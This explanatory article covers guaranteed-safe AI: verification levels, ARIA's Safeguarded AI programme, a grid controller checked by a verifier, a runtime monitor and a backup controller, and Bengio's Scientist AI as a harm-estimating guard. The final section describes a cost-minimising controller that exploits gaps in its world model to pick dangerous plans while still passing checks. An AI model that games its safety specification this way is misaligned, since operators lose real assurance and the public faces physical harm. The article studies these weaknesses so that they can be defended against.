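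### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
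| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Logic, with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
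| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | A reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

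The levels in different columns aren't equivalent. The braking car had a Level 3 specification ("don't hit the obstacle") and a Level 9 verifier. One system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at Level 8 or above. The proofs this requires are very expensive today because they take highly specialised work, but the researchers expect AI to do most of it. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker.

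### An electricity grid in three parts

Grid operators keep spare power plants running at part load in case something fails. Dalrymple (2025) writes in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that balancing supply and demand costs Britain's National Grid more than £3 billion a year. He proposes that experts, with help from AI, turn requirements such as "always maintain Y minutes of backup power" into equations. An AI controller could then run the grid with smaller reserves if it could prove it would stay within the limits.

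Suppose a small grid depends on a 60 MW gas plant. If the plant fails, a battery has to replace it for 30 minutes while a reserve plant starts up. The specification is that the battery always holds at least 60 MW × 0.5 h = 30 MWh. The world model describes how the battery charges and discharges. It also assumes that only one plant fails at a time and that the reserve plant starts within 30 minutes.

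The controller makes money by selling stored power. With 50 MWh in the battery, it proposes to sell 40 MW for 15 minutes, which would use 10 MWh. The verifier approves, because 40 MWh would remain. It also approves a second sale, which would leave exactly 30 MWh, but rejects a third.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on this approach. Its original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes one way to run the verifier during operation, based on the Simplex architecture that protected the water tank. Before each action, the verifier has to certify that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't certify this in time, the backup takes over, relying on the certificate from the previous step. For this grid, the backup would stop all sales and recharge the battery.

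Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. If the battery should hold 40 MWh but holds only 37, perhaps because it has aged, the monitor can switch to the backup while there is still enough energy for an emergency. The backup is essential because shutting down the grid would not make it safe.

The reserve plant's starting time is harder to monitor. If the plant takes 45 minutes to start in freezing weather, the grid needs 45 MWh from the battery in the meantime. A battery holding only 30 MWh would leave the grid 60 MW short for the last 15 minutes. As with the brakes on the wet road, the operator may not discover the problem until an emergency. Regular test starts, including on cold days, could reveal it earlier.

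### How doubts about the model weaken the guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for including such doubts. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for *n* steps, the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at 1 in 100,000 and a step every five minutes, the guarantee is 99.7% for a day but only 35% for a year. These are lower limits, so the grid may do much better than the proof guarantees.

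They suggest approving an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before each extension. This makes each proof easier and gives engineers regular chances to correct the model. It doesn't reduce the yearly risk by itself, because 365 daily guarantees multiply to the same 35%. Someone also has to estimate ε from experience of the real grid, because a proof about the model can't provide it.

### What ARIA funded and what it changed

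ARIA set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. His plan called for AI systems that would help experts write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. ARIA would then demonstrate the result in at least one area, such as grid balancing, where the AI had to beat existing operations on performance and robustness.

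ARIA first funded 22 theoretical projects to develop mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In August 2026, 15 were active and seven had closed, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised another £14.2 million in 2025 for software and user interfaces. Nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

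ARIA had reserved £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but it stopped the selection in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help because general-purpose models were improving so fast. The money went to the software tools instead.

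ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, which could have included a grid, but allowed the first-phase projects to continue to their scheduled end. ARIA said the original plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that this had proved wrong. Dalrymple had hoped to persuade the world to use the most powerful AI only inside verified systems. Ammann, the new programme director, writes in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

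The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, proposals for a further call are due by 31 October 2026, and a separate team will test each verified system by attacking it.

Computers suit the method better than grids do, because people designed them and specified what each instruction should do. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as a precedent. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

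The results for physical systems are mostly preparatory. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. This work is useful, but it is far from a working controller with a guarantee. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so a verified AI running a grid looks unlikely by then. ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tried the method on grids, so the change of plan isn't evidence that the method fails there.

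### Keeping several explanations of the world

A monitor with a single world model can be badly wrong when the evidence fits several explanations. Bayesian methods keep many explanations and give each a probability, which they adjust according to how well its predictions match the evidence. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and his colleagues proposed a system based on this idea, called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could also guard another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

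Suppose a grid controller wants to overload a transformer for an hour. The transformer is already warmer than usual, and the guard has three explanations (the figures are invented):

| Explanation | Probability of explanation | Risk of fire if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Hot weather | 90% | 0.1% |
| Blocked cooling fan | 9% | 1% |
| Failing insulation | 1% | 50% |

The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.68%, and most of it comes from an explanation that has only a 1% chance of being true. If the limit is 0.5%, the guard blocks the action. A guard that used only the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the action.

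This is less strict than Fulton and Platzer's method, which let the learner take only actions that were safe under every remaining candidate model. Under their rule, the guard would forbid the overload however unlikely the insulation was to fail.

The probabilities are hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the exact calculation is usually impossible in practice, so they suggest training neural networks to approximate it. The approximation should improve with more training, but until it is good enough, the guard depends on a learned component that may itself be outside its competence. If the network gave failing insulation a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the estimated risk would fall to about 0.23% and the overload would go ahead. If none of the explanations included the insulation, the guard would miss that danger.

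Dalrymple and colleagues would still count such an estimate as a guarantee if it was certain to approach the right value with enough computation. This is much weaker than what most people would expect "guaranteed" to mean.

### World models written as programs

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They suggest, among other things, having language models write the world model as a computer program that people can read. WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, writes a Python program that predicts what an agent's actions will do, and revises it when the predictions fail. PoE-World combines many small programs, each describing one regularity. Their developers tested both systems mainly in games and other simple simulated worlds.

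*Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes a related experiment on a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method analysed the network and wrote a readable Python program that did the same job. This allowed the researchers to use Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The speaker calls the experiment a toy example.

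The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition. Nobody can prove that a program describes a real grid correctly, because a grid has no such definition. Engineers can only compare the program's predictions with measurements, so the program could still be wrong in situations they haven't measured.

Readable code makes assumptions easier to find. Suppose a language model is given data from ten starts of the reserve plant, all in mild weather, and writes a rule that the plant is always ready within 30 minutes. An engineer who reads that rule can ask whether it holds in frost. In a black-box simulator, the same assumption would be spread across millions of numbers.

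This helps only if somebody reads the line. Amazon's extracted policy rules already take a lot of work to review, and a model of a national grid would be far longer. Ammann expects the specifications and assumptions to become what people have to audit most carefully, and ARIA is funding tools to help them. Using AI to write the programs therefore makes a world model easier to write, but shifts much of the work to reviewing it. AI-written code may also be harder to review than handwritten code, because no engineer remembers why a particular line is there.

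### Can anyone model people and biology well enough?

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even with such rules, he adds, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the grid example, one would need to know the state of every transformer as well as the laws of electricity.

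Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then has to prove that the AI is safe in every case. For example, a grid model can allow for demand rising by up to 2,000 MW in five minutes for any reason, without predicting when millions of viewers will put the kettle on at half-time. The verifier can then require enough reserve to cover that rise.

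Allowing for everything people might do, instead of predicting what they will do, works when a few numbers can summarise their behaviour. It works badly for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a patient might misread the advice and take ten times the dose. A verifier that had to allow for that would reject almost every useful answer. Excluding such behaviour from the model would require predicting what patients will do.

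Biology is harder still. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks some of the proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues want DNA synthesis machines to refuse dangerous sequences, which could mean two very different checks. The first is comparing an order with a list of known pathogens. The critics' argument hardly applies to it, because this is a software problem and engineers could plausibly prove that the machine always makes the comparison. The second is deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence would be harmful. The argument is strong here, because that decision requires knowledge of biology that nobody has yet.

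Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But the AI's knowledge might be a Level 1 model that nobody can read. Its success would show that an accurate model can exist, but not that people could audit one. An AI could also cause some kinds of harm with little understanding, since it is easier to damage a grid than to predict exactly how it will fail.

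Proponents' most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. A regulator might also trust a figure of "99.99% safe" calculated from a wrong model more than an honest list of tests.

### Proofs that depend on the hardware

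Even a proof about software relies on a model of the computer that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In a well-known attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that stored values change in the next row. A correct proof that the program never writes to that row would not rule this out, because in its model of the computer, only writing changes memory.

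One remedy is to extend the proofs down to the hardware, starting with simple sensors and memory devices that reveal any tampering, then building larger systems from verified parts. Each new layer removes some assumptions but adds others about the materials and physics below it. ARIA's plan to have a separate team attack the verified systems makes sense because an attacker doesn't have to accept the model's assumptions.

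### Defining harm

Dalrymple's 2024 plan gives an example of a formal safety specification, which requires the probability that somebody is harmed who would not have been harmed if the AI had done nothing to be less than 1 in 10,000. Suppose engineers simulate a million equally likely futures, and harm follows the AI's actions in 300 of them. In 250 of those, everyone harmed would have been harmed anyway. The other 50 give a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the AI meets the specification.

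Comparing the AI with doing nothing is too lenient if the AI has replaced the grid's human operators. If it did nothing, nobody would balance the grid, which would soon collapse. Almost any harm the AI caused would have happened anyway, so even a very bad AI could pass. Comparing it with the operators it replaced would be better, but the engineers would then have to model the operators too.

Simple limits can also be incomplete. One of Dalrymple's sample requirements in 2025 was that voltage must never fall below a set level. He was writing soon after the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which investigators later traced to voltages that had risen too high. Dalrymple offered the requirement only as an illustration, and grid engineers know they need both limits, but a verifier would have enforced only the one it was given.

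Nobody has an agreed definition of harm for general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute may stop matching real harm once an AI optimises for it. They see more hope in defining safety for a whole system. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though they can't formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree, so that people can decide which verdict they prefer.

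### A controller that finds what the model leaves out

If engineers estimate the model's error rate, ε, by watching human operators run the grid, they could badly underestimate the danger from an AI that searches for the cheapest plan. Suppose the controller can choose from a million plans, and the model wrongly labels 100 of them safe because it leaves out the wear on transformer insulation. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of these. But overloading transformers saves money, so the 100 might also be the cheapest plans, in which case a controller that minimises cost would always choose one of them.

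The omission makes some dangerous plans look better than they are, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them, even if the controller has no bad intentions. The formula (1 − ε)^*n* holds only if ε applies to the plans this controller would choose.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by requiring specifications that an AI can satisfy completely. For example, a controller told to keep costs below a fixed daily limit would have no reason to look for further savings once it met that limit. It would therefore be less likely to exploit the model's errors, although an acceptable plan could still overload a transformer by chance.

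They also suggest that the specification should forbid the AI from taking the system into conditions where the model's theories are no longer known to be accurate. For the grid, such a rule could keep every transformer within the loads that engineers have studied. This would prevent many of the plans that exploit the model's omission of insulation, even though the model would still have no equation for wear. But somebody has to know that load needs a limit. If the danger came from something nobody measured, such as moisture in the transformer's oil, the AI could take the grid outside the conditions where the model is known to be accurate without breaking the rule or setting off the monitor.
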